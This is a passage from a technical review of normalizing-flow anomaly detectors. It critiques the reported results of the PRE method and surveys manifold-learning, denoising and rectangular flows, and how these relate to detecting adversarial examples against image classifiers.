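The amount of training might partly explain the results. Going by the batch sizes and step counts that Osada and colleagues list, the CIFAR-10 flow processed about 11.5 million images, or some 230 passes through its training set. The TinyImageNet flow processed about 720,000, and the ILSVRC2012 flow about 280,000, which is less than a quarter of the 1.28 million images in that dataset. Amount of training can't be the whole explanation, because the flow with the least training did well. But a flow that never processed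 most of its training set is unlikely to have learned the manifold of natural photographs precisely, so the good scores on ILSVRC2012 probably have some other cause.

On ILSVRC2012, the average AUROC over seven kinds of anomaly was 95.63% for round-trip error and 95.92% for PRE. The largest gain from the penalty was 0.77 points, on CW images with confidence 10. The paper reports one figure per test, without error bars. With 1024 images of each kind, an AUROC near 95% has a standard error of about half a point from the choice of images alone. Comparing two scores on the same images is more precise than that, but retraining the flow from a different starting point could also change the results.

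### Why the shell test misses Carlini-Wagner images

The shell test performs near chance on CW images because deviations in two groups of latent coordinates cancel in the total norm. Osada and colleagues found this by splitting Glow's 3072 latent coordinates into the 2688 that it sets aside in three successive halvings (1536 + 768 + 384) and the 384 that go through every level.

For a standard Gaussian, the larger group should have a norm of about √2688 ≈ 51.85 and the smaller one about √384 ≈ 19.60. The squares of the two norms add up to the square of the total norm, so the total stays at 55.43 if the larger group's norm rises to 52.05 and the smaller group's falls to 19.06.

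The split shows that the CW images are unusual in latent space and that the shell test's single norm hides this. Checking the two norms separately would be easy and might improve the test, but the paper doesn't report AUROCs for it.

Splitting the norms gives weaker evidence for the claim that round-trip error succeeds because it uses the whole latent vector. The round trip never compares either group with a Gaussian. An unusual pattern in z raises the error only if the inverse magnifies rounding more at that point, and splitting the norms doesn't test whether it does.

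### Choosing λ with the test anomalies

The researchers tuned λ, the strength of the penalty, on faces and weak PGD images, and the published averages include the results on those images. The table gives the AUROC at each of the six values of λ they tried. They chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for the other two datasets.

| Flow and anomaly | λ = 0 | λ = 10 | λ = 50 | λ = 100 | λ = 500 | λ = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
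| CIFAR-10, faces | 92.53 | 93.40 | 93.62 | 93.60 | 91.94 | 90.81 |
| CIFAR-10, weak PGD | 91.66 | 92.95 | 92.23 | 92.09 | 89.21 | 85.08 |
| TinyImageNet, faces | 46.68 | 79.99 | 93.13 | 95.55 | 98.41 | 98.33 |
| TinyImageNet, weak PGD | 92.86 | 94.05 | 95.13 | 95.04 | 92.53 | 90.83 |
| ILSVRC2012, faces | 94.65 | 94.64 | 94.56 | 94.89 | 93.02 | 88.92 |
| ILSVRC2012, weak PGD | 93.96 | 93.96 | 93.93 | 94.24 | 92.36 | 89.30 |

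The choice of λ hardly matters on CIFAR-10, where any value from 10 to 100 gives results within a point of each other. It matters a lot on TinyImageNet, where a developer who had no sample anomalies and guessed λ = 10 would get 79.99% on faces instead of 95.55%. As λ grows, the shift increasingly determines the score, and PRE behaves more like the shell test. This makes PRE better at detecting the TinyImageNet faces, which are far from the shell, but worse at detecting weak PGD images, many of which are close to it. No single value is best for both, so the developer has to decide in advance which anomalies matter more.

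### Normal images with very high scores

PRE's average AUPR is 91.96% on CIFAR-10, 92.29% on TinyImageNet and 90.51% on ILSVRC2012, about four to five points below its AUROC. In a balanced test, a gap like this shows where in the ranking the mistakes are. The calculations below use the paper's figures and don't come from a published critique.

Let p = 1 − AUROC, the share of pairs in which a normal image outranks an anomalous one. AUPR is close to its lowest possible value when all of these mistakes come from one small group, a fraction p of the normal images, that outranks every anomaly. Once the detector has caught a fraction r of the anomalies, it has also flagged that whole group, so its precision is r/(r + p). Averaging this over r from 0 to 1 gives

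lowest AUPR ≈ 1 − p · ln((1 + p)/p)

Round-trip error in the CIFAR-10 flow detects pure noise with an AUROC of 97.45%, so p = 0.0255 and the lowest possible AUPR is about 90.6%. The published AUPR is 90.78%, which is close to this minimum, so nearly all the mistakes must come from about 2.5% of the normal images (26 out of 1024), which the flow reconstructs worse than almost any noise image.

| Flow and anomaly | Score | AUROC | AUPR | Lowest AUPR for that AUROC |
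|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise | Round trip | 97.45 | 90.78 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-10, noise in 2 × 2 blocks | PRE | 96.64 | 88.91 | 88.5 |
| CIFAR-10, bedrooms | PRE | 97.43 | 92.12 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CW with confidence 0 | PRE | 95.00 | 89.98 | 84.8 |
| ILSVRC2012, noise in 2 × 2 blocks | PRE | 97.75 | 91.42 | 91.4 |
| TinyImageNet, bedrooms | PRE | 99.01 | 92.51 | 95.4 |
| TinyImageNet, living rooms | PRE | 99.46 | 94.96 | 97.2 |
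| TinyImageNet, faces | PRE | 95.55 | 70.62 | 86.0 |

If 2.5% of normal images score higher than nearly every anomaly, a threshold that flags only 1% of normal images will miss nearly every anomaly. The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the share of anomalies a detector can catch for any pair of AUROC and AUPR values. At a 1% false alarm rate, PRE with the CIFAR-10 flow could catch at most about 2% of the noise in 2 × 2 blocks, 13% of the bedrooms, 22% of the weak PGD images and 39% of the CW images with confidence 0.

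These limits assume that anomalies are the positive class. The paper doesn't state this, but it is the natural reading because Osada and colleagues define every score so that higher values indicate anomalies.

The likely cause is familiar images near which the flow's inverse is unstable. Behrmann and colleagues found such inputs close to ordinary training images. The restricted scale factors in this Glow should make them rarer but can't rule them out. The penalty helps only when it shifts an anomaly's score enough to exceed the scores of these images. It does this for strong PGD images and pure noise, where both AUROC and AUPR are close to 100%.

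### Figures that contradict each other

In each of the last three rows of the table, the AUROC and AUPR cannot both be correct. For TinyImageNet faces, the AUROC is 95.55% in the published paper and the AUPR is 70.62% in its supplement, but no ranking of 1024 normal and 1024 anomalous images can produce both. The figures for bedrooms and living rooms conflict in the same way, by a smaller margin.

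The two sets of results may come from runs with different settings. For instance, an AUPR of 70.62% would be compatible with the AUROC of 79.99% that PRE reached at λ = 10, but this is a guess. Until someone explains the conflict, the penalty's reported improvement of the face result, from 46.68% to 95.55%, depends on a figure that another figure from the same group contradicts. The sweep over λ does support the improvement, since AUROC rises steadily from 46.68% at λ = 0 to 98.41% at λ = 500.

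Some results for the rival methods are wrong too. For towers with the CIFAR-10 flow, the autoencoder has an AUROC of 7.83% and an AUPR of 66.37%, but the highest AUPR possible in a balanced test is 1 − ln(2/(1 + AUROC)), which is about 38% here. The complexity correction's AUPR of 58.80% is also impossible given its AUROC of 5.03%, and the tower figures for three other rivals fall outside the possible range as well. Correcting these errors would not change the order at the top. Even with a perfect score on towers, the autoencoder's average AUROC would rise only from 66.2% to 74.6%, and the complexity correction's from 71.8% to 80.4%.

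### Missing tests and controls

The most conspicuous gap in the tests is SVHN, a dataset of house numbers that is the standard example of likelihood failing under a CIFAR-10 flow. Both parts of PRE may well fail on it. Behrmann and colleagues measured a low round-trip error for SVHN, and Osada and colleagues reported in 2024 that its latent norms are near 55.4, where the penalty is almost zero. The two measurements come from separately trained flows, so PRE's failure on SVHN is only a prediction.

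A different flow could make the results better or worse. With the ResFlow models that Kim and Yoon trained, the shell test scored 93.4% on house numbers, so a penalty based on the shell would probably help there. But for a ResFlow trained on MNIST digits and tested on FashionMNIST clothing, the shell test scored 0.6%. Almost every normal digit was further from the shell than almost every item of clothing, so PRE's penalty would shift the normal images more than the anomalies and make detection worse.

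The CW results on TinyImageNet and ILSVRC2012 are puzzling because they seem higher than any detector should be able to score. At confidence 0, the attack should leave an image unchanged if the classifier already misclassifies it. Osada and colleagues write that they attacked 1024 randomly chosen test images, and the TinyImageNet classifier misclassifies about a third of such images before any attack. A detector that caught every altered image could only guess on the unaltered third, so it would score about 0.66 + 0.34/2 = 83%. Round-trip error scored 92.43%. On ILSVRC2012 the limit is about 84% and the published score is 94.59%.

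The simplest explanation is that the researchers attacked only images that the classifier got right and didn't report this. A more worrying possibility is that the attack software changed every image slightly, for instance by leaving fractional pixel values where the originals had whole numbers from 0 to 255, and that the flow reacted to this change instead of the attack. The problem barely affects CIFAR-10, where the classifier was wrong on only 4% of ordinary images.

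Storing the normal and attacked images in the same format would help settle this, as would adding random noise of the same size as the attack to normal images. If harmless noise raised the round-trip error as much as an attack does, the detector would also flag grainy photographs. A similar check would be useful for the faces and scenes, which the researchers cropped and rescaled before testing. CIFAR-10 images didn't need this processing, so the groups may differ in sharpness as well as in subject.

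Osada and colleagues also leave adaptive attacks, which try to fool the detector as well as the classifier, to future work.

Other groups could answer some of these questions by repeating the tests, but as of December 2026 all the published evidence on PRE's accuracy appears to come from the group that invented it. Kim and Yoon compared their method with six other flow-based scores, but not with PRE. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, cite PRE but don't list it in their main comparisons, where the only flow is a Glow result that they credit to Serrà and colleagues.

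### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose that a detector catches 90% of hostile inputs and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. By the limits worked out above, this is far better than PRE could manage on weak PGD or CW images with the CIFAR-10 flow. Suppose also that one input in 10,000 is hostile. Out of a million inputs:

- 100 are hostile, and the detector catches 90 of them.
- 999,900 are normal, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

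Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms (0.9%) are real. Someone checking them by hand would go through about 111 false alarms for each real one. Half of the alarms would be real if the detector flagged only 90 of the 999,900 normal inputs, a false alarm rate of about 0.009%.

A test with 1024 normal images can't show that a detector meets this standard. One false alarm in 1024 images is a rate of 0.1%. Even a detector with no false alarms in the test could have a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), and at that rate only about 3% of its alarms would be real. Measuring a rate of 0.009% would take at least tens of thousands of normal images.

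## Can a flow learn the data manifold and measure distance from it?

The penalised detector gets its signal from rounding and from the length of the latent vector, neither of which measures how far an input is from the data manifold. Brehmer and Cranmer's manifold-learning flow comes closer to measuring this distance, because it learns a surface through the data and compares each input with a point on that surface.

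### From latent coordinates to a distance

If the data have d coordinates and the surface has n dimensions, the flow splits the latent vector f(x) into u, with n coordinates, and v, with the other d − n. It then sets v to zero and maps back to x′ = f⁻¹(u, 0). The projection error is ‖x − x′‖.

In exact arithmetic, the projection error is zero exactly when x lies on the learned surface, which consists of all the points f⁻¹(u, 0). If x is on the surface, v is already zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing. Otherwise, (u, v) and (u, 0) are different latent vectors, and an invertible flow can't map both back to the same input, so the error is positive. On a computer, rounding adds further error, which matters if the flow's inverse is unstable.

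The projection error can't be smaller than the true distance to the surface, because x′ is on the surface and the true distance is measured to the nearest point on it. But it can be much larger. For example, the coupling layer f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂ − 3x₁), with outputs u and v, has the line x₂ = 3x₁ as its surface. The input (0, 1) has u = 0 and v = 1, so setting v to 0 and inverting gives x′ = (0, 0), and the projection error is 1. The nearest point on the line is (0.3, 0.9), only 0.32 away. On a curved surface the ratio of projection error to true distance varies from place to place, so two inputs equally far from the surface can get quite different scores.

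Training an ordinary flow does not align u with the data manifold, because its Gaussian treats all latent coordinates alike. An earlier design, the pseudo-invertible encoder, gives v a very narrow Gaussian to fix this. But a single scaling layer can absorb the difference in width, so the flow can fit the data equally well with the coordinates misaligned. The flow therefore has to be trained directly to learn the manifold. On a test surface in three dimensions, Brehmer and Cranmer measured a mean projection error of about 1.25 for the pseudo-invertible encoder and 0.003 for their own design.

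### Why maximum likelihood can choose the wrong surface

Brehmer and Cranmer add a second flow, h, which models the density of u and so the density of the data along the surface. They use the example of a rotating line to show why we can't simply train both flows to maximise that density.

The data are points (0, t) on the vertical axis, with t drawn from a standard Gaussian. The model is a line through the origin at an angle α to the horizontal, with a Gaussian of standard deviation σ along it. The right answer is α = 90° and σ = 1. Projecting a data point onto the line gives the coordinate t · sin α, so the best σ for a given angle is sin α, and the average log-density is then

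−1.42 − log(sin α)

This is −1.42 at 90° and 2.63 at 1°, and it grows without limit as the line approaches the horizontal. Projecting onto a nearly horizontal line squashes all the data into a tiny region around the origin, where the model can make the density arbitrarily high. The likelihood describes only the projected points, so it does not penalise how far the projection moved them.

Adding λ times the squared projection error to the loss helps but doesn't remove the bad solution, because the mean squared error, cos²α, never exceeds 1, while the log-density has no upper limit. If σ always takes its best value, the correct line is a stable solution only when λ is above ½, and even then training moves towards the horizontal from any angle with sin α below 1/√(2λ). For λ = 100 this threshold is about 4°, so the outcome depends on where training starts.

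Brehmer and Cranmer avoid the problem by separating the two tasks. In the manifold phase they adjust f to reduce the squared projection error and ignore the likelihood. In the density phase they freeze f and adjust h to raise the likelihood of u. The line turns to 90° in the first phase, whatever σ is, and σ then settles at 1 in the second. Training can alternate between the phases or finish one before starting the other. The separation also saves a lot of computation, because the density on the surface contains the term

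½ log det(JᵀJ)

where J is the d × n Jacobian of the map from u to the surface. Coupling layers offer no shortcut for this determinant, but it doesn't depend on h, so the density phase can leave it out.

Even with this training, the surface is reliable only where there are data. When Brehmer and Cranmer trained on points concentrated at the top of a circle, the learned curve followed the circle there but drifted away at the bottom. A rare but normal input from the bottom would have a large projection error and cause a false alarm.

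### The first detection test

Their one detection experiment used data on a curved two-dimensional surface in three dimensions. The anomalies came from the same distribution, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to each coordinate. These are the median AUROCs over five training runs:

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary flow, likelihood | 99.0% |
| Manifold-learning flow, alternating phases | 98.6% |
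| Manifold-learning flow, one combined loss | 97.4% |
| Manifold-learning flow, one phase after the other | 96.1% |
| Pseudo-invertible encoder, better of two versions | 97.2% |

For models with both a likelihood and a projection error, the table gives the result for whichever did better. The ordinary flow still performed slightly better than the manifold-learning flows, although the manifold-learning flows did better on the other measures in the experiment.

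The projection error had little room to improve on likelihood in this experiment. About 2% of the noisy points end up within 0.003 of the surface, which is the mean projection error of the ordinary points, so no detector can reliably tell them apart. The anomalies were also easy for likelihood to detect, since noise makes data more spread out and likelihood fails mainly on anomalies that are simpler than the training data. The experiment confirms that the projection error works as a distance, but it doesn't show that it can detect those simpler anomalies, which are the reason people wanted an alternative to likelihood.

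### Denoising flows

A surface has no volume, so an ordinary flow trained on data lying exactly on one can raise its density there without limit. Horvat and Pfister (2021) avoid this in *Denoising Normalizing Flow* by adding noise to the data, which gives the surface some thickness. They then train the flow to put the noise into v.

Each training step takes a clean input x, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to get x̃, and computes u and v from x̃. The loss is

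−log q(x̃) + λ‖x − f⁻¹(u, 0)‖²

where q is the flow's density for noisy data, with a Gaussian of standard deviation σ for v. The second term compares the reconstruction with the clean input. To make it small, the flow has to keep the noise out of u. A single loss therefore trains the surface and the density together, with no alternating phases.

The theory comes from an earlier paper, *Density estimation on low-dimensional manifolds* (Horvat and Pfister, 2021). If the surface is smooth enough, and the noise is small and only perpendicular to it, the noisy density at a clean point is the density on the surface multiplied by the peak of the noise density. Dividing by that peak, (2πσ²)^(−(d−n)/2), recovers the density on the surface. With one off-surface direction and σ = 0.1, the peak is about 4. The correction requires knowing the dimension of the surface, n, because it appears in the exponent.

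Horvat and Pfister tested the method on a thin spiral in the plane. The density of an ordinary flow collapsed onto isolated points, and the manifold-learning flow failed to learn the right density under any training schedule they tried. The denoising flow learned the right density. In this experiment, they treated any point with v above σ/3 as having zero density, which is in effect an off-manifold test that doesn't require mapping the point back to data space.

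According to *A Review of Change of Variable Formulas for Generative Modeling* (2023), the added noise must be larger than the data's variation away from the manifold and considerably smaller than the variation along it. Without that gap, the flow can't separate directions along the manifold from directions away from it. *From Core to Detail* (2026) describes a flow trained with noise of standard deviation 0.05, redrawn at every step. Its latent coordinates form a spectrum ordered by entropy, in which the noise appears as a floor, and the coordinates at that floor trace straight lines perpendicular to the manifold. This is useful for a detector because, at least near the manifold, setting v to zero along such lines moves an input to the nearest point on the manifold, so the projection error equals the true distance.

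### Rectangular flows

Caterini, Pleiss and colleagues (2021), in *Rectangular Flows for Manifold Learning*, object to training the surface without regard to density. A flow can learn the right circle but map u onto it very unevenly, so that most of the data falls in a small range of u. The second flow then has a needlessly difficult distribution to learn. In their example, two-phase training usually found the circle but got the density on it wrong.

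Their remedy is to keep ½ log det(JᵀJ) in the training loss, together with the likelihood of u and a penalty on the squared projection error. The flows are called rectangular because J has more rows than columns. They compute the determinant exactly or estimate its gradient from random vectors, using an iterative method for solving linear equations. Both methods are slow. On MNIST, one pass through the data took about 2400 seconds on four graphics processors with the exact method, and 213 seconds on one with two-phase training. To avoid the bad solutions that Brehmer and Cranmer warned about, they usually trained on projection error alone for the first 25 passes and then phased in the likelihood.

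Later designs also combine the likelihood with a reconstruction loss. *Canonical normalizing flows for manifold learning* (2023) does so because the likelihood alone doesn't ensure that the model can rebuild x. *Lifting Architectural Constraints of Injective Flows* (2023) also trains on both but drops the requirement that the network consist of invertible layers. Dropping it can make reconstruction error a less reliable signal for detection. Brehmer and Cranmer, who tried a version with a separate, non-invertible encoder, point out that the encoder may not exactly invert the decoder, so even a point on the surface can have a non-zero error.

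Caterini and colleagues tested detection on the clothing and digit images, with surfaces of 20 dimensions. They used the likelihood of each image after projection and measured the accuracy of a single threshold:

| Training method | Trained on clothing, digits as anomalies | Trained on digits, clothing as anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact determinant | 91% | 92% |
| Estimated gradient, one random vector | 78% | 97% |
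| Estimated gradient, four random vectors | 89% | 77% |
| Two phases | 96% | 98% |

An ordinary flow trained on clothing assigns higher likelihood to digits than to clothing, so this is an improvement. It seems to come from the low-dimensional surface, because two-phase training, which leaves out the determinant, did best in both directions.

Projection error did much worse. It was lower for clothing than for digits, whether the flow had trained on clothing or digits, so a detector trained on digits would accept clothing and flag digits. The same thing happened with two-phase training, which optimises projection error in a separate phase. Caterini and colleagues suspect a bias in the architecture. Ordinary likelihood has the opposite bias and favours digits.

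Neither training method produced models that detected house numbers well as anomalies after training on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 models also generated very poor images, with FIDs above 640, so the surfaces they learned were probably far from real photographs.

### Adding likelihood to projection error

If the two scores fail on different inputs, their sum may fail on fewer. Razavi, Mehmanchi and colleagues (2023) argue for this in *Out-of-distribution detection using normalizing flows on the data manifold*, using a semicircle of radius 1. The data lie on the arc, with angles drawn from a Gaussian centred on the top, so inputs near the ends are rare. They consider four points, A to D. The table supplies example positions for these points and uses λ = 10.

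| Point | Position | −log density after projection | Squared distance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | On the arc, near one end | 2.19 | 0 | 2.19 |
| B | 0.2 from the arc, near one end | 2.19 | 0.04 | 2.59 |
| C | 1 from the arc, above the top | 0.69 | 1 | 10.69 |
| D | 0.2 from the arc, above the top | 0.69 | 0.04 | 1.09 |

Judged by likelihood alone, A, a genuine data point, looks stranger than C, which is far from the arc. Distance alone can't separate B from D, but Razavi and colleagues want to flag B and accept D, because a small deviation is more believable where data are plentiful. With a threshold of 2.4, the sum flags B and C and accepts A and D.

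If the data are points on a surface plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, then near a fairly flat surface the −log density of an input is roughly its value on the surface plus distance²/(2s²), up to a constant. The sum is therefore close to an ordinary likelihood for noisy data, with λ = 1/(2s²), so it is sensible but could fail in the same way as ordinary likelihood.

The score that they actually use is closer still to ordinary likelihood. They train a single Glow, without added noise, on the loss

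−log p(u) − log p(v) − log |det J_f(x)| + λ · C(x, x′)

and use the same combination to score inputs. (The paper prints a plus sign before the log-determinant, which contradicts its own formula for the density.) The first three terms are the full likelihood of an ordinary flow, off-surface coordinates included, and not the density after projection that the semicircle uses. C is the average penalty over all pixel values, and λ is 100.

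For the penalty they compare the squared error with the Huber function. For a pixel error e and a threshold δ, it is

½e² if |e| < δ, and δ(|e| − ½δ) otherwise

With δ = 0.1, the Huber function reduces the penalty for an error of 0.5 from 0.125 to 0.045. This is meant to keep a few pixels that the surface can't reproduce from dominating training. In a detection score, though, it also shrinks the large errors that would reveal an anomaly.

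The next table gives the AUROC (in per cent) of the combined score with the squared penalty, for surfaces of different dimensions. "Likelihood" is the likelihood under an ordinary Glow, and "complexity" corrects that likelihood for compressed image size, using the method Serrà and colleagues introduced. "Flat colour" means images of a single colour.

| Trained on | Anomaly | Likelihood | n = 1000 | n = 500 | n = 100 | n = 50 | n = 10 | Complexity |
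|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Digits | 66.2 | 75.1 | 91.6 | 90.6 | 93.5 | 99.0 | 100 |
| SVHN | Clothing | 86.3 | 89.6 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 100 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 40.8 |
| SVHN | Bedrooms | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 64.7 |
| SVHN | Faces | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 42.3 |
| SVHN | Flat colour | 54.3 | 54.5 | 57.9 | 56.2 | 68.1 | 75.2 | 100 |
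| CIFAR-10 | Digits | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 35.9 | 93.0 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clothing | 1.6 | 3.1 | 6.7 | 12.2 | 31.7 | 85.7 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 5.7 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 11.9 | 86.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bedrooms | 54.1 | 54.3 | 54.2 | 52.3 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 77.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 48.6 | 48.7 | 50.0 | 48.8 | 54.7 | 68.8 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flat colour | 11.2 | 15.7 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 39.6 | 53.8 | 100 |
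| CelebA | Digits | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.2 | 52.7 | 89.4 | 100 |
| CelebA | Clothing | 13.0 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 16.0 | 33.7 | 83.5 | 100 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.7 | 78.2 | 79.0 | 74.5 | 65.5 |
| CelebA | Bedrooms | 69.8 | 70.7 | 73.8 | 78.5 | 80.1 | 75.0 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 6.1 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 13.5 | 93.5 |
| CelebA | Flat colour | 11.1 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 15.5 | 44.8 | 65.9 | 100 |

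With ten dimensions, the projection error corrects the rankings on digits and clothing, which likelihood had got almost entirely wrong. It doesn't correct them on house numbers (SVHN), which the models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA still rank as more normal than their own test images about seven times out of eight. This is probably because house numbers have low contrast and similar average colours to CIFAR-10 photographs, so even a crude surface passes close to them, while a white digit on black is far from any image on the surface.

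The complexity correction does better than the combined score on five of the six anomalies for CIFAR-10 and five of the six for CelebA. When the model is trained on SVHN, the combined score clearly beats the correction on the three photograph collections, but plain likelihood already scores at least 99% on them.

The Huber penalty does even worse on these colour images. For the model trained on CIFAR-10 with n = 10, it scores 0.8% on digits and 4.9% on clothing, compared with 93.0% and 85.7% for the squared penalty. Razavi and colleagues still recommend the Huber penalty, partly because of an experiment on greyscale images. They trained models with a three-dimensional surface on digits and set the threshold at the highest score of any test digit. The Huber version accepted fewer house numbers as in-distribution. The better penalty therefore depends on the data.

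Adding the complexity term to their own score raised the AUROC on SVHN to about 92% for models trained on CIFAR-10, whatever the dimension or penalty. For models trained on SVHN, the combined score gave an AUROC of about 8% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on faces, far below that of either method alone. These results would be expected if the combined score mostly flagged images for being easy to compress and the projection error contributed almost nothing.

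The paper reports no AUROC for projection error alone in these tests, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement at n = 10 comes from the extra term in the score and how much from that term's effect on the flow during training.

### How many dimensions should the surface have?

Suppose normal data vary with standard deviations of 1, 0.5 and 0.01 in three directions, and an anomaly lies 0.2 away from them in the third. A flat surface of dimension n = 2 gives normal inputs errors of around 0.01 and the anomaly an error of 0.2, which is easy to detect. With n = 1, normal inputs have errors of around 0.5, so the anomaly does not stand out. With n = 3, every error is zero.

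The right n is occasionally known. In the simulated particle collisions Brehmer and Cranmer worked with, the laws of physics confine 40 measurements to a 14-dimensional surface. For photographs, nobody knows the right n or whether there is only one. Brehmer and Cranmer suggest training flows with several values of n and comparing their projection errors. Their likelihoods can't be compared because the units change with n, from density per unit of length when n is 1 to density per unit of area when n is 2. When Brehmer and Cranmer tried several values of n on CelebA, with one short training run for each, performance seemed to level off from about 100 dimensions.

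Razavi and colleagues got some of their best detection results on the same dataset with 10 dimensions, although their ten-dimensional model reproduced the main features of a face but not the background. This casts doubt on the idea that the detector works by learning the data manifold. A surface that can't reproduce the training images is more like a crude filter that happens to distort digits more than faces. The best n also depends on the anomaly. For the model trained on CelebA, 50 dimensions were best for detecting bedrooms and 10 for digits, so someone who doesn't know what the anomalies will be can't choose between them.

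Small surfaces make adversarial examples particularly hard to detect. Moving an input can't change its true distance from a fixed surface by more than the distance moved. A PGD attack on a 32 × 32 colour image with a budget of 2/256 moves it by at most 0.43. In Razavi and colleagues' comparison of designs with n = 500, the mean squared error per pixel value on CelebA was between 0.004 and 0.02. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that corresponds to projection errors of about 3.5 to 7.8 for ordinary faces. A detector that measured true distance could therefore detect the attack only if the errors of ordinary images were very uniform. Detection may still be possible because the projection error can change by more than the true distance, but none of the detection experiments by Brehmer and Cranmer, Caterini and colleagues or Razavi and colleagues included adversarial examples.

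### Surfaces with several pieces

All of these flows parametrise the surface with one set of coordinates u, which can take any value in n-dimensional space, so the surface is a single connected piece without holes. Caterini and colleagues note that handwritten digits may form ten separate pieces, one for each digit. A flow has to join them with bridges, and an input on a bridge between the 3s and the 8s has a projection error of zero even though it resembles no training image. The likelihood should be low there, so this case supports combining the two scores better than the semicircle example does.

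Closed loops cause the opposite mistake. Photographs of an object turning through a full circle form a loop, but u runs along a line whose ends can't join. Some normal views will fall in the gap and have a positive error. A shape like this needs several overlapping sets of coordinates, called charts. Kalatzis and colleagues (2022) built a flow with several charts. Brehmer and Cranmer suggest a mixture of flows for separate pieces, though they didn't know how easily it would train. Brehmer and Cranmer's single-chart flow learned the overall shape of the Lorenz attractor, a butterfly-shaped set with two branches and a dimension of about 2.06, but the result had visible artefacts.

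*On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha, 2019) examines how such bridges affect invert-and-classify, a defence against adversarial examples. The defence searches a generative model's latent space for a vector that maps close to the input, then classifies the resulting image instead of the input, in the hope that projection onto the manifold has removed the attack.

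They argue that if the classes are far enough apart compared with the noise in the data, there is a density threshold above which the true distribution splits into separate regions, each containing at most one class. A continuous model can't split its latent distribution into separate regions. They prove that if the latent distribution is a mixture of fewer Gaussians than the data have regions, the model's high-density set has a different number of regions from the true one. Some points therefore have high density under the model but low density under the true distribution, and the defence can "correct" an adversarial example to a point off the manifold.

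They tested this with Real NVP flows on three two-dimensional datasets: two crescents, three spirals and two concentric circles. One version had one latent Gaussian too few. The other had one for each class and used the labels in training. Jang and colleagues pushed 200 points off each pair of crescents or circles, and proportionally more off the spirals, by 0.2 at right angles to the curve, and measured how far the defence's output was from the original point. (They call this the projection error, but it differs from ‖x − x′‖ because it requires knowing the original.)

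| Dataset | Too few Gaussians | One Gaussian per class |
|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| Circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

With too few Gaussians, the defence left points further from their originals, on average, than the attack had. Using as many Gaussians as classes cut the error to 23–29% of its previous value.

Not all of that improvement comes from removing the bridges. The search can also fail by starting near the wrong piece and getting stuck there, and the version with one Gaussian per class made this less likely by starting a search on each piece. In a further experiment, both versions had the same number of starting points. The version with one Gaussian per class still came closer to an ideal projection, but this was judged by eye from plots of the decision boundaries.

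The remedy needs class labels and assumes that each class is one connected piece, which is doubtful for a class such as "dog" that covers many breeds and poses. Feng, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Topology-Matching Normalizing Flows for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Robot Learning*, loosen that assumption by learning a latent distribution for each class that can have several peaks. But their detector uses likelihood, so their results don't show whether a better-matched surface would improve projection error on real images.

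## Do adversarial examples lie off the data manifold?

Osada and colleagues use one detector for both unfamiliar images and adversarial examples because they expect both to lie off the data manifold. A photograph of a bedroom lies off a manifold of animal and vehicle images because of its subject, and an altered photograph of a cat should lie off it because the attack has added a pattern that no real photograph contains. If this is right, an off-manifold test can detect attacks without any information about the classifier. PRE's AUROCs of at least 92% on PGD and CW images are consistent with the claim but don't establish it, since PRE doesn't measure distance from the manifold.

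### Small steps in a high-dimensional space

Near any image, a smooth surface is almost flat, so we can split a small step away from the image into a part along the surface, which leads to another realistic image, and a part perpendicular to it, which leads off the surface. Suppose the surface has k dimensions and the whole space has n. A random step is equally likely to point in any direction, so on average a fraction k/n of its squared length lies along the surface. The part along the surface is therefore about √(k/n) times as long as the whole step.

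Suppose that photographs lie on a 30-dimensional surface in the 3072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images. A random step then has a component along the surface of about √(30/3072) ≈ 0.099 times its length. PGD with a budget of 2/256 can move an image by at most 0.43, and a random step of that length goes about 0.04 along the surface and 0.43 away from it. Almost any small change, even a harmless one, therefore takes an image off the manifold. Faint grain with a standard deviation of two brightness levels out of 255 moves a photograph as far as this attack can, so distance alone can't be used to distinguish them.

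PGD attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's error, which depends on training. The training images lie on the surface, so they determine how the classifier's scores should change along it but hardly constrain how the scores change away from it. Suppose the score changes by 1 per unit of distance in the best direction along the surface and by 5 in the best direction off it. The gradient then has length √(1² + 5²) ≈ 5.1. An attack that follows it needs a step of only 0.2 to change the score by 1, and almost all of that step is off the surface. An attack that stays on the surface needs a step of 1. If the classifier ignored off-surface changes, its gradient would lie along the surface, and so would attacks that follow it.

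### Boundary tilting

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) explain how a classifier can become sensitive to off-surface changes without losing accuracy. Suppose data in the plane vary a lot along x and hardly at all along y, and the vertical line x = 0 is the boundary between two classes. Tilting the line about the origin brings it much closer to the data but reclassifies very few points, because the data barely extend along y.

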